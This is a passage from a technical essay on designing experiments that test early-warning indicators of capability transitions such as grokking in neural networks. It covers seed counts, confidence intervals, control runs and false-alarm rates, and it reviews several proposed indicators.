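The same pattern appeared in language models. The experimenters took Qwen2.5, a family of openly released models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from a multiple-choice exam. They ran 80 seeds per mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they could not produce an answer in the right format. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, they all reached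 about that level or better. The distribution of overall training loss across seeds had a single peak, so the loss did not reveal the split.

Resetting the top of a trained model is a low-compute substitute for training it again from the beginning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied Pythia models trained separately from ten seeds at each size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, and the others learned it at widely varying training steps. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. The researchers tested each ability on a single prompt, so the timing may vary less for an ability measured over many prompts.

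A configuration with a split outcome, where some runs acquire the capability and others don't, is useful for testing an indicator. The runs have identical settings, so an indicator can't succeed merely by distinguishing one group of settings from another.

### How many seeds

Suppose nine of ten runs grok. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be quite different, and a confidence interval gives the range. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. With an observed rate p in n runs, and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

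[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) showed that it performs erratically. When the true rate is 50%, its nominal 95% interval contains that rate only 89% of the time with ten runs and 92% with 40. The interval also shrinks to a single point when every run succeeds, wrongly implying that failure is impossible. For samples of 40 or fewer, the paper recommends the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval.

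| Observed rate | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% to 76% | 33% to 67% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 60% to 98% | 74% to 97% | 83% to 94% |
| 100% | 72% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

Ten seeds are enough to tell a configuration that nearly always groks from one that nearly never does, but not to reliably separate a rate of 60% from one of 90%. Ootani treats any difference below about 30 percentage points at ten seeds as noise. Compared with ten seeds, thirty narrow the confidence interval on the rate by about a third, and a hundred narrow it by more than half. Beyond that, halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

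Estimating an indicator's hit rate takes more runs than the table suggests, because only runs that reach the transition count towards it. To get 30 transitions, an experimenter needs about 110 runs at a grokking rate of 27%, or about 34 at 90%.

Pairing can reduce the number of seeds in a comparison. Each run under one condition then has a partner under the other with the same seed. The variance of the difference between the two results is

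Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term is zero when the seeds are unrelated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that pairing therefore helps only if seeds that do well under one condition tend to do well under the other. In Ootani's thread comparison, 53 seeds grokked under both conditions, 21 only with one thread and 28 only with four. The rates differed by 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points when the seeds are paired. With two unrelated sets of 300 seeds, the margin would have been 7.0 points, and matching the paired result would have taken about 700 seeds per condition.

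Pairing runs by seed does not help when comparing models of different sizes, because the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights. Two indicators are easy to pair, though, because the experimenter can compute both from the same checkpoints.

Testing a frozen rule on fresh seeds shows whether it works beyond the seeds used to develop it. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes an experiment on a program that solves logic problems by random search. An automatic tuner tried every setting on the same seed and soon found settings that did very well on it, but the advantage did not carry over to 1,000 other seeds. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* used a better procedure in one of its tests. It defined a timing measure on seeds 0 to 14, then trained transformers with seeds 15 to 29 to check it. That test included only runs that grokked, which is reasonable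 for studying timing but means it cannot measure false alarms.

### What counts as a replicate

Repeating a training run with new seeds tests whether a result holds up under chance variation, but not whether it holds under different settings. Confusing the two is a well-known error in biology. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives the example of a researcher who believes that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice and tests many animals from one strain of each. The two strains may differ in intelligence for reasons unrelated to inbreeding. Because the claim is about strains, the researcher has one outbred replicate and one inbred replicate, however many mice are tested.

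Lazic and colleagues surveyed 200 animal studies and found that 22% had replicated the right unit, 46% had not, and the rest gave too little information to tell. They warn that no statistical analysis can make up for replicating the wrong unit.

The 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run are repeated measurements of a single run, so they count as one replicate. Runs with different seeds are separate replicates, but only for claims about the configuration they share. For a claim about other configurations, thirty seeds at one configuration count as one replicate.

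Results from a single configuration can look decisive and still be badly misleading. At a weight decay of 1.0, all ten networks grokked in the 97-hour experiments described earlier, but none of the runs did in Ootani's ten-hour experiments. An indicator's reliability can also depend on the configuration. Howe found that his simplest indicator raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs once he switched to a different artificial language.

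An indicator might catch 60% of transitions in half of all configurations and 100% in the other half, for an average of 80%. An experimenter who runs 300 seeds at one configuration will measure about 60% or 100%, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true average. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average when the experimenter picks configurations at random and every run reaches the transition.

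| Layout of 300 runs | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 configuration, 300 seeds | 20 points |
| 10 configurations, 30 seeds each | 6.6 points |
| 30 configurations, 10 seeds each | 4.2 points |
| 100 configurations, 3 seeds each | 2.8 points |

By this measure, the best layout would use one seed per configuration. Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* comes close, with 384 configurations and one seed each. When Kataria reran ten of them with five seeds, the grokking time typically varied by 8% around its average, and seeds accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time. Induction heads seem to form at similarly consistent times. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each and got narrow intervals for the time of the transition.

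But a single seed can't show whether a configuration groks in some runs and not in others. In Kataria's data the variation reached 18% near the boundary between settings that grok and settings that don't, where chance can decide whether a network groks within the allotted steps. Running about ten seeds per configuration is a compromise that will reveal most of these splits, and the experimenter can add seeds where the outcomes disagree.

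### A layout and its cost

The runs then form a hierarchy, with seeds inside configurations and configurations inside tasks. For modular addition, 1,000 runs could be divided like this:

| Purpose | Configurations | Seeds each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the alarm rule | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Testing it on new seeds, same configurations | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Testing it on new configurations | 30 | 10 | 300 |
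| Testing it where outcomes split | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Control runs | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The configurations should differ in the settings that change when the transition happens, mainly coverage and weight decay, and some should also differ in network size. The experimenter should report a hit rate for each configuration before averaging, because an average of 80% could come from half the configurations scoring 60% and half scoring 100%. Any margin of error for the average should be calculated from the spread between configurations.

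For induction heads, where a run takes more compute and the seed seems to matter less, ten configurations with three seeds each would be a reasonable start. The study would still cover only two tasks, so a claim that an indicator works on capabilities in general would have only two replicates, however many seeds were run for each task.

The modular-addition runs take little compute. Ootani reports 67 seconds for a representative run on an ordinary processor, so 1,000 runs would take about 19 hours on one machine. The same run took 162 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, because such a small network gains nothing from it. In comparing devices, Ootani also gives 301 seconds for the ordinary processor. If that is the time per run, 1,000 runs would take three and a half days. Storage is also a minor concern, since 120 checkpoints from each of 1,000 runs would fill about 6 gigabytes at four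 bytes per weight.

Larger models make repeated runs much slower. The addition models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* each took up to six hours to train on one GPU. Training 200 seeds of a single size could therefore take up to 50 days on that GPU, and the full 1,000-run layout up to about 250 days.

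## Control runs in which the capability never arrives

A researcher who examines only the runs that acquired a capability can find warning signs that mean nothing. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrated this with simulated populations that had no underlying reason to collapse. The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability that an innocent person would match the evidence for the probability that a person who matches is innocent. In a case whose conviction the California Supreme Court reversed in 1968, a mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than one chance in 12 million of matching the culprit's description. Even with odds that low, several people in a city of millions might match.

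In the simulations, animals were born and died at random, at rates that depended on the size of the population. At the settings that Boettiger and Hastings illustrate, births and deaths balance at about 504 animals, and below about 250 deaths outpace births until the population dies out. They held every setting constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point and only bad luck could carry one below 250. This happened to 266 of them. (The paper puts the number of simulations at 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. Its remark that about 1% collapsed fits the larger number.)

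Boettiger and Hastings then calculated two standard warning signs, variance and autocorrelation, in a moving window over the data before each collapse. Autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before. Both tended to rise before the collapses, in many cases far more than in a random sample of all the simulations. A second model with different equations showed the same bias.

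The rise comes from how a healthy population collapses by chance. Births and deaths normally pull the numbers back towards 504, so a population can only cross 250 through a rapid string of losses. Readings taken during that string are similar to one another and far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. The effect depends on how often readings are taken. In an earlier trial, which Boettiger describes in *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, 129 of 1,000 stable populations collapsed, but the trends in variance looked the same in the collapsed and surviving groups because the fatal fluctuation was too brief to show up in the readings.

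Boettiger and Hastings do not count these signals as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because each population was still more likely to recover than to die at the time of the forecast. Other populations presumably went through similar dips and recovered, but a sample of collapses leaves them out. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching tipping point gave no false signals in the 266 cases, though Boettiger and Hastings caution that it may not be immune to them. Experiments with replicates avoid the selection error because the experimenter keeps every population, whether or not it collapses.

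### The runs that a grokking study discards

Researchers who study training also select runs by their outcome, sometimes for good reasons. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) studied when in training a network's eventual solution becomes fixed. They changed the weight decay for 500 steps during the plateau, restored it, and measured how much earlier or later the network generalized. One run could require more than 3,000 of these branches, so they needed runs with a long plateau and a clean jump to generalization.

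Lin and Wang first trained 1,000 networks for 10,000 steps each to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity, and 177 finished with a test accuracy of at least 95%. Of these, 105 also met the other two criteria, which were a gap of at least 5,000 steps between fitting the training examples and starting to generalize, and a rise from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Lin and Wang analyzed the first 30 of the 105. On a second task, where three of 50 input bits determined the answer, they kept 24 of 508 runs. Networks learning modular addition grokked so consistently that Lin and Wang used 16 seeds without screening.

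This selection suits a study of mechanism, but a test of an indicator needs the discarded runs. Suppose an indicator rises in all 105 selected runs and in 40% of the 823 that did not reach 95%. Anyone who looked only at the selected runs would think the indicator was correct every time and miss 329 possible false alarms. The 72 networks that generalized without meeting the other criteria are also needed to test whether the indicator works when the plateau is short or the rise is gradual.

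Lin and Wang's own measure would be hard to test with control runs. It is a shift in the time of generalization, so it is undefined for a network that never generalizes, and nobody could count its false alarms.

The 823 runs are not all good controls, either. The selected networks took at least 5,000 steps to generalize, which is half the training limit, so some of the 823 would probably have generalized with more training.

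### Four kinds of control run

Howe separates runs that would have acquired the capability with more training, runs that learned the wrong structure, and runs he built so the capability could not form. Trap runs are a special case of the last group, but they test something different enough to deserve their own row.

| Kind of run | How to make it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | End training, or cut off the record, before a transition that would have come later | Whether the alarm comes early enough to be seen in an unfinished run; it cannot measure false alarms |
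| Settled on a wrong solution | Train on fewer examples than the critical dataset size, or leave a shortcut in the data | Whether the indicator responds to any stable solution or only to the right one |
| Blocked | Remove data or architecture that the capability needs | How often the alarm goes off when the capability is impossible |
| Trap | Block the capability, but give the indicator another reason to rise | Whether the indicator tracks the capability or something that merely tends to accompany it |

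Experimenters can introduce shortcuts by accident. Howe's first artificial language let models copy repeated text using only its position. If a passage always recurs at the same distance, a model can copy from that many tokens back without learning to match one token with another. Howe caught this in a preliminary test and varied the distances.

### Runs that stopped too soon

The most common labelling error is to treat a run that has not yet acquired the capability as one that never will. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the probability that a network gave to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples. They fitted a simple model to the changes in these probabilities over stretches of 500 steps, and raised an alarm when the model's error exceeded ten times its baseline in two consecutive stretches.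 On new seeds, the rule detected four of the five runs that grokked and raised an alarm in six of the twelve that did not.

Some of the six false alarms may have been correct warnings of a transition that would have come after training stopped. Training lasted at most 6,000 steps, and the twelve controls seem to have had little or no weight decay, which delays grokking. Wang and colleagues report that some of their networks without weight decay generalized only after more than 500,000 steps.

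If three of those six networks but none of the other controls would eventually have grokked, the rule caught seven of eight transitions and raised false alarms in three of nine controls. That would lower the false-alarm rate from 50% to 33%.

Mislabelling can also make an indicator look better than it is. Suppose a network would grok at step 20,000 and the indicator would start to move at step 15,000. If training stops at step 6,000, the experimenter will count the run as a control with no false alarm, even though it ended before the indicator would have moved. Adding a hundred such runs would make the reported false-alarm rate very low without testing whether the indicator raises false alarms in networks that never grok.

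Control runs also have to cover the same stretch of training as the runs they are compared with. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) included a control trained on random answers, to check that continued training and weight decay alone did not change the measured quantity. But the analysis never compared the control with the grokking runs at matching points in training, so the control showed only that networks don't generalize from random answers. In the same study, 37 of 64 runs continued to the maximum length, while every run in the configuration chosen for analysis stopped well before that.

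Longer control runs are more likely to contain a false alarm, because each check is another chance for one. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, about 10% of control runs will have at least one false alarm after 10 checks, and about 63% after 100. Experimenters should therefore report how long each control ran, and score controls over a period that matches the waiting times before transitions in the other runs.

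To estimate how many controls stopped before the capability could arrive, the experimenter can continue a random sample of them to, say, ten times the original training limit. If some then acquire the capability, the runs that were not extended belong in an undecided group, separate from the hits and false alarms. The simplest way to create a stopped-early run deliberately is to take a finished run with a known transition and cut off its record before that point, which needs no extra training.

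### Blocking the capability without changing too much else

Blocking the capability removes any doubt about whether it would have arrived later. On modular addition, experimenters usually block it by training on random answers, but each pair of numbers needs its own. If all pairs with the same sum share an arbitrary answer, such as 52 for every pair that adds up to 17, the network can still learn to add the numbers and look up the result. For this reason, *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* warns that a lookup with 113 entries, one for each sum, would defeat the purpose of the control.

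Blocking a capability always changes something else too, and the indicator may respond to that other change. In one part of the analysis, Xu compared networks that grokked with a weight decay of 1.0 against controls trained without weight decay. Any quantity that depends on weight decay could separate these two groups perfectly, even if it is unrelated to grokking.

In Howe's grokking experiments, one probe appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms on fresh control runs. It had mostly been detecting the intervention he used to shift the timing of the transition.

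The experimenter can reduce this risk by blocking the capability in two unrelated ways, as Howe did with data and architecture. If the indicator raises alarms under one block but not the other, its behaviour depends on the block. When some runs of a configuration succeed and others fail, the failed runs avoid this problem because they share their settings with the successful ones, but they may just need more training to gain the capability. Blocked runs are certain to fail, so a good study needs both kinds of control.

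### Traps and the spectral-entropy study

A blocked run can also be too easy a test, because the indicator will stay quiet if the block removes everything that would make it rise. Howe expected his precursor, the previous-token head, to form even in runs without repeated text. It did not, because the model had no other use for it in his first language. In his second language the model did have another use for it, so the indicator raised false alarms in all the blocked runs.

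Ecologists and other scientists know this kind of failure. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early warning signals but never undergo a critical transition. Boettiger also cites Kéfi and colleagues, who found the signals before transitions other than the one they were supposed to detect. Testing a warning signal only on quiet, steady systems will reveal neither problem.

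A grokking study provides a clear case of an indicator that moved without the capability arriving. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked at how a network's internal representations spread out across their possible directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation along each of d directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

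H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln d

The entropy equals 1 when the variation is spread evenly over all the directions and 0 when it lies along a single one. Truong and colleagues propose 0.609 as the critical level for grokking. In their transformers, which had 128 directions, this corresponds to variation spread evenly over about 19 of them.

Ten transformers learned addition modulo 97. In all ten, the entropy fell sharply before the network generalized (grokked), by an average of 1,020 steps. That lead time comes from detecting a fall of more than 0.05 over five readings. The level of 0.609 is a different criterion, the average entropy at the moment of grokking. The ten values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some networks grokked before their entropy fell to the average. In a later set of five networks, three were still above 0.609 when they grokked, so an alarm set at that level would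 have come too late for them.

Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention heads, to add numbers modulo 41. It memorized its training examples within 500 steps. Its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the proposed critical level, while its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task also crossed that level and grokked at about step 1,600. An alarm based on entropy would have gone off for both networks.

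Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. They also measured how closely the perceptron's representations matched the angles on a circle that transformers use to add. A perfect match scores 1, and the perceptron never scored above 0.052. The network had compressed its representations into some other structure. Entropy measures how concentrated the variation is, so it cannot distinguish a useful structure from a useless one.

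It is less certain why this perceptron failed to grok. Truong and colleagues attribute the failure to the architecture and cite earlier work in which such networks never grokked modular arithmetic. However, Lin and Wang's modular-addition networks also had no attention heads, and they grokked consistently. They represented both numbers with one shared table, which may have helped. The perceptron could have settled on a wrong solution, or it could have needed more than 80,000 steps. Because it was a single network, it is proof that entropy can fall without grokking by step 80,000, but little evidence of how often that happens.

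A better control would train the same transformer on a random answer for each pair of numbers. If its entropy fell below 0.609 while it memorized the answers, the alarm would certainly be false. In general, a control should include whatever else could move the indicator, but not the capability. For an indicator based on the total size of the weights, for instance, the control should combine random answers with settings that make the weights shrink.

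### How many controls are enough

A detector that raises no alarm in ten control runs may still have a high false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance drops to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one alarm more than 95% of the time.

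| Control runs, none with an alarm | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If none of n control runs produces a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. Howe requires at least five control runs on each side of any split between training and test data, a minimum he adopted after setting a threshold with only one. Five runs are enough to expose a detector that nearly always raises false alarms, but if all five are clean, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. Across his language-model experiments, he reports no false alarms from his final detection rule in 33 blocked runs, which gives an upper bound of 8.7%.

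If one control run produces a false alarm, supporting a false-alarm rate under 5% takes 93 runs instead of 59, and supporting a rate under 1% takes 473 instead of 299. The experimenter has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding controls after an alarm until the bound looks acceptable would invalidate the calculation. Setting the alarm threshold on the same runs would also invalidate it.

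A detector that never fires also raises no false alarms. On a second group of seeds, Wang and colleagues' rule raised no false alarms but missed every network that grokked. The bound on false alarms therefore means little without the rule's hit rate.

Experimenters should report a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of control run. Suppose a detector is silent in 180 blocked runs and raises an alarm in all 60 trap runs. The pooled false-alarm rate is 25%, but with only 20 trap runs it would have been 10%. The pooled rate depends on the experimenter's mix of runs, whereas the separate rates of 0% and 100% show where the detector fails. The mix also affects the probability that an alarm is correct.

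The bound also depends on what counts as a replicate. If the detector raises no alarm in any of the 300 control runs proposed earlier, the formula gives a bound of 1% on the false-alarm rate, but only for the 30 configurations those runs cover. The bound on the share of all configurations in which a detector fails, as Howe's did in his second language, is 9.5%, because the sample size is then 30.

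That layout used ten seeds per configuration to show where the outcome varied by seed, but a blocked run cannot acquire the capability with any seed. For blocked and trap runs, the experimenter can therefore use many configurations with one seed each. A hundred configurations of each kind would take 200 of the 300 runs. If either group had no failures, that would suggest a failure rate below 3% for that group across configurations like those sampled. The other 100 runs could go to networks that settle on wrong solutions. Their outcome may still depend on the seed, so several seeds per configuration would be useful.

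## Choosing the indicators to test

Every training run records its loss, so an indicator based on the loss curve needs no extra measurements. Other indicators need the weights, the activity of individual neurons, or the gradients, which measure how the loss on a batch of examples would change if each weight were adjusted slightly. A developer has access to all of these, but an outside evaluator often doesn't. A few indicators also need a description of the mechanism behind the capability, which nobody has for a capability that hasn't appeared yet.

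We have better reason to expect an indicator to move before the transition if it is based on more detailed knowledge of the network, but such an indicator is also harder to use on a large model. Experiments on small models can measure how much the extra knowledge improves prediction.

### Oscillations in the loss curve

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether grokking can be predicted from the first 400 steps of training. They trained small transformers on arithmetic tasks, including addition modulo 97, with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. In one run, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 300 steps, but accuracy on held-out examples took about 7,000 steps to catch up.

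Their indicator is the Hjorth activity of the training loss, a statistic first used on brain recordings. It equals the variance of a signal after its slow trend has gone. Removing the trend matters because the loss falls steeply while the network memorizes, and the raw variance would mostly measure that fall. (The paper prescribes a low-pass filter for this, but such a filter keeps the slow trend and removes the fast changes. Anyone repeating the work should use a high-pass filter.)

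Irina Rish, a co-author, explained the reasoning in the Communications of the ACM article *Training Neural Networks to Grok*. Some quantity tends to vary widely and oscillate before a major transition in a complex system, such as an epileptic seizure. Earlier researchers had also noticed that grokking rarely occurred without slingshots, cycles in which the weights grow and the loss then spikes. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) treats the link between slingshots and grokking as only an empirical association.

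The main evidence from Notsawo and colleagues is a pair of maps over the same grid of settings, one showing the activity in the first 400 steps and the other showing accuracy on held-out examples after 10,000 steps. They point out that the two maps look alike. The comparison uses no alarm threshold, so it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

The grid includes settings at which the network failed to generalize, but these differ from the successful settings in learning rate or weight decay, which can affect the oscillations directly. Large learning rates, for instance, increase the oscillations without producing grokking. Comparing successful and failed runs of a single configuration would avoid this problem.

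Howe, who uses the oscillations as a baseline, describes the method as predicting whether a network will grok. It does not predict when the network will do so. Rish suggests saving computing time by stopping runs early if the oscillations are absent. For that use, the worst error is to miss a transition, because the experimenter would abandon a run that would have grokked.

### The size of the weights

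The total weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In a typical grokking run, the norm rises while the network memorizes, then falls under weight decay, and the network groks during this fall.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* found that the weight norm at grokking varied little within each set of runs. In arithmetic modulo 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training went from 30% to 65%. In another set of runs, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to grok sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

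If a network groks when its weight norm reaches a known level, an experimenter could predict when it will grok by extrapolating the norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* gives a theoretical reason to try this. Weight decay shrinks the norm exponentially, so the delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorized and general solutions. For example, if the norm falls from 80 to 70 over 1,000 steps and keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it will reach a threshold of 55 about 1,800 steps later.

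But the extrapolation needs the right level, which depends on the configuration. The level was about 63 at a weight decay of 0.3, 55 at 1 and 49 at 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the clock grew from 29 to 97 hours. With a level of 63 instead of 55, the same extrapolation would predict grokking after about 800 steps instead of 1,800.

An intervention in the same study shows a more serious problem. After memorization, the experimenters rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. The networks still grokked. The median time to grok was 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual value, 4,077 at the usual value and 13,426 at 1.15 times. Over that range, each increase of 0.1 in the multiple roughly doubled the median time.

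The norm was constant in these runs, so it could not be used to predict the transition. This shows that a quantity can control when a transition happens and still be a poor indicator of it.

The effect also depends on architecture. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network so that the size of most weights no longer affects the output. In one such transformer, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as the amount of training data changed. Only the norm of the final weight matrix, which produces the output, stayed consistent, varying by 3–5%. Keeping this network's weights large at most doubled the time it took to grok.

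Other researchers dispute that the norm matters at all. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* cites work by Golechha in which networks grokked on real-world images and text without weight decay while the norm was increasing. An alarm triggered by a falling norm would miss those transitions.

### Synergy, cascades and the local learning coefficient

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured how far neurons carry information jointly that they do not carry separately. Their measure, the O-information of n variables, is

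Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(j) − H(all except j)]

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over each variable j. Three copies of the same coin flip give Ω = 1, which indicates redundancy. Now take two independent coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three determine the third, but no single one reveals anything about another. This gives Ω = −1, which indicates synergy.

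Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on modular addition. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters for the most synergistic one. They expected synergy to rise early because the network has to combine features to form a general solution.

Synergy peaked before grokking at weight decays of 0.1 and 2. At 10 and 50, the networks never grokked and synergy was lower, but weight decay that strong could reduce synergy for reasons unrelated to grokking. At 0.1, synergy also peaked, fell and rose again before the network generalized, so a rule fixed in advance would have to specify which rise counts. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and statistical tests.

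Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, borrowed a method from earthquake modelling. The method connects a network's parameters in an artificial graph and treats the largest 10% of gradient values as active. Each active parameter passes part of its value to its neighbours, which may become active in turn. Wang counted the activations in each cascade and fitted the relationship between the largest cascade and the number of parameters N:

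largest cascade ∝ N^D

If D is 1, doubling the size of the network doubles the largest cascade. On modular addition, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after. D stayed above 1 in Wang's controls, which were networks of the same architecture that had not generalized within the training budget. But D was also above 1 in the successful networks before they grokked, so a value above 1 can't distinguish a network that will never grok from one that hasn't grokked yet.

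Wang also reports that the two groups diverged 100–200 epochs (passes through the training data) before generalization. That divergence would be a better basis for an alarm, but it doesn't yet show how much warning an individual run would have. Networks grokked anywhere from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000, so some grokked too early to have 100 epochs of warning.

The crossing of D = 1 is also visible only in hindsight, because Wang measured time relative to each network's grokking epoch, which is unknown until the network groks. On an ordinary time axis, the successful networks showed no evident crossing. In a second task, D crossed 1 in the opposite direction. D can't be computed for a single run because it comes from comparing networks of different sizes.

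The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted increase in loss shrinks. In a network with one weight, w, and a loss of w², the range of weights with a loss below ε has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near its minimum and the coefficient is 1/4. For a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling weights near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises.

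The coefficient could change before a transition if a developing mechanism makes the network's output depend on more of its weights. So far, researchers have mainly used it to identify stages of training after they happened, as Howe notes of work by Hoogland and colleagues. Howe also warns against indicators that nobody has scored for false alarms. One of his own indicators, computed from the spectrum of a matrix without labelled answers, looked promising at first but failed when he tried to confirm it.

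### Xu's commutator defect

Suppose a training program adjusts the weights for batch A and then for batch B. If the gradients were the same everywhere, doing B first would lead to the same weights. On a curved loss surface, the first adjustment changes the gradient for the second, so the order can matter. Xu measures this difference with the commutator defect:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

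Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the weights after training on batches A and B in each order, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and η is the step size. The bars mean the length of a vector, as in the weight norm. Each measurement requires four gradient calculations, and Xu uses the median of several measurements with different pairs of batches.

The defect can change even when the curvature doesn't, as an example with a single weight w shows. Let the loss be w²/2 on batch A and (w − 1)²/2 on batch B, so the gradients are w and w − 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting point of w = 3, training on A then B gives 2.53, while B then A gives 2.52, a gap of 0.01. The two initial steps are 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing the gap by their product gives a defect of 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. Starting from w = 1.5, the gap is again 0.01, but the steps are only 0.15 and 0.05, so the defect is 1.33,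 eight times as large.

The defect behaves like curvature divided by the size of the gradient, so it could rise after memorization partly because the gradients have become small. In Xu's networks, the curvature may shrink along with the gradients, which would offset some of this. An experimenter should record the gap and the gradient sizes separately, which takes no extra computation.

Xu expects the defect to rise early because the network memorizes in one region of weight space and has to leave that region to reach the general solution. On this account, curvature builds up before the network leaves. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

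Xu first tested the alarm on modular arithmetic and then on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings must track how many parentheses are open at each point in a string.

| Task | Runs that grokked | Alarm before grokking | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, main learning rate | 12 | 12 | 600 to 1,600 |
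| SCAN | 12 of 13 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 |
| Dyck | 15 of 16 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 |

Xu reports 14 early alarms on Dyck in some places, but the table of individual runs lists 15. On SCAN, one run grokked without an alarm, so the hit rate is 11 of 12.

The lead times depend heavily on how Xu dates the transition. The main analysis requires at least 98% accuracy at three consecutive measurements. By that rule, three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001 had lead times of 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps. A later analysis of the same setting dates grokking to the first measurement at 95% or above, and the lead times fall to 400, 1,200 and 800 steps. In another Dyck run, the alarm came at step 900, when accuracy first passed 98%, but accuracy kept oscillating until step 11,900. The lead time is zero if the transition is dated to the first crossing and 11,000 steps if it is dated to the end of the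 oscillation.

#### Whether anyone counted false alarms

Xu reports no false positives in six control runs on SCAN and Dyck, all trained without weight decay, but that figure means only that none of the controls grokked. Xu does not report how often the defect crossed the threshold in these runs, or whether it did so in the one SCAN run and one Dyck run that failed to grok in the main experiments.

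The modular arithmetic experiments provide some unfavourable evidence. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) includes two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, that the networks never grokked. The defect still rose to 30–50 times its baseline in networks trained on these two operations, well above the tenfold threshold. It rose by a comparable amount in networks trained on the other operations without weight decay, which also did not generalize. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

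In the networks that grokked, the defect reached at least 513 times its baseline, and in the two operations that didn't grok, it reached at most 47 times. A threshold of 100 would separate these groups, but it would give a later warning than a threshold of ten, so the lead times in the table would no longer apply. Xu also notes that the two groups overlap early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

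#### What the interventions add

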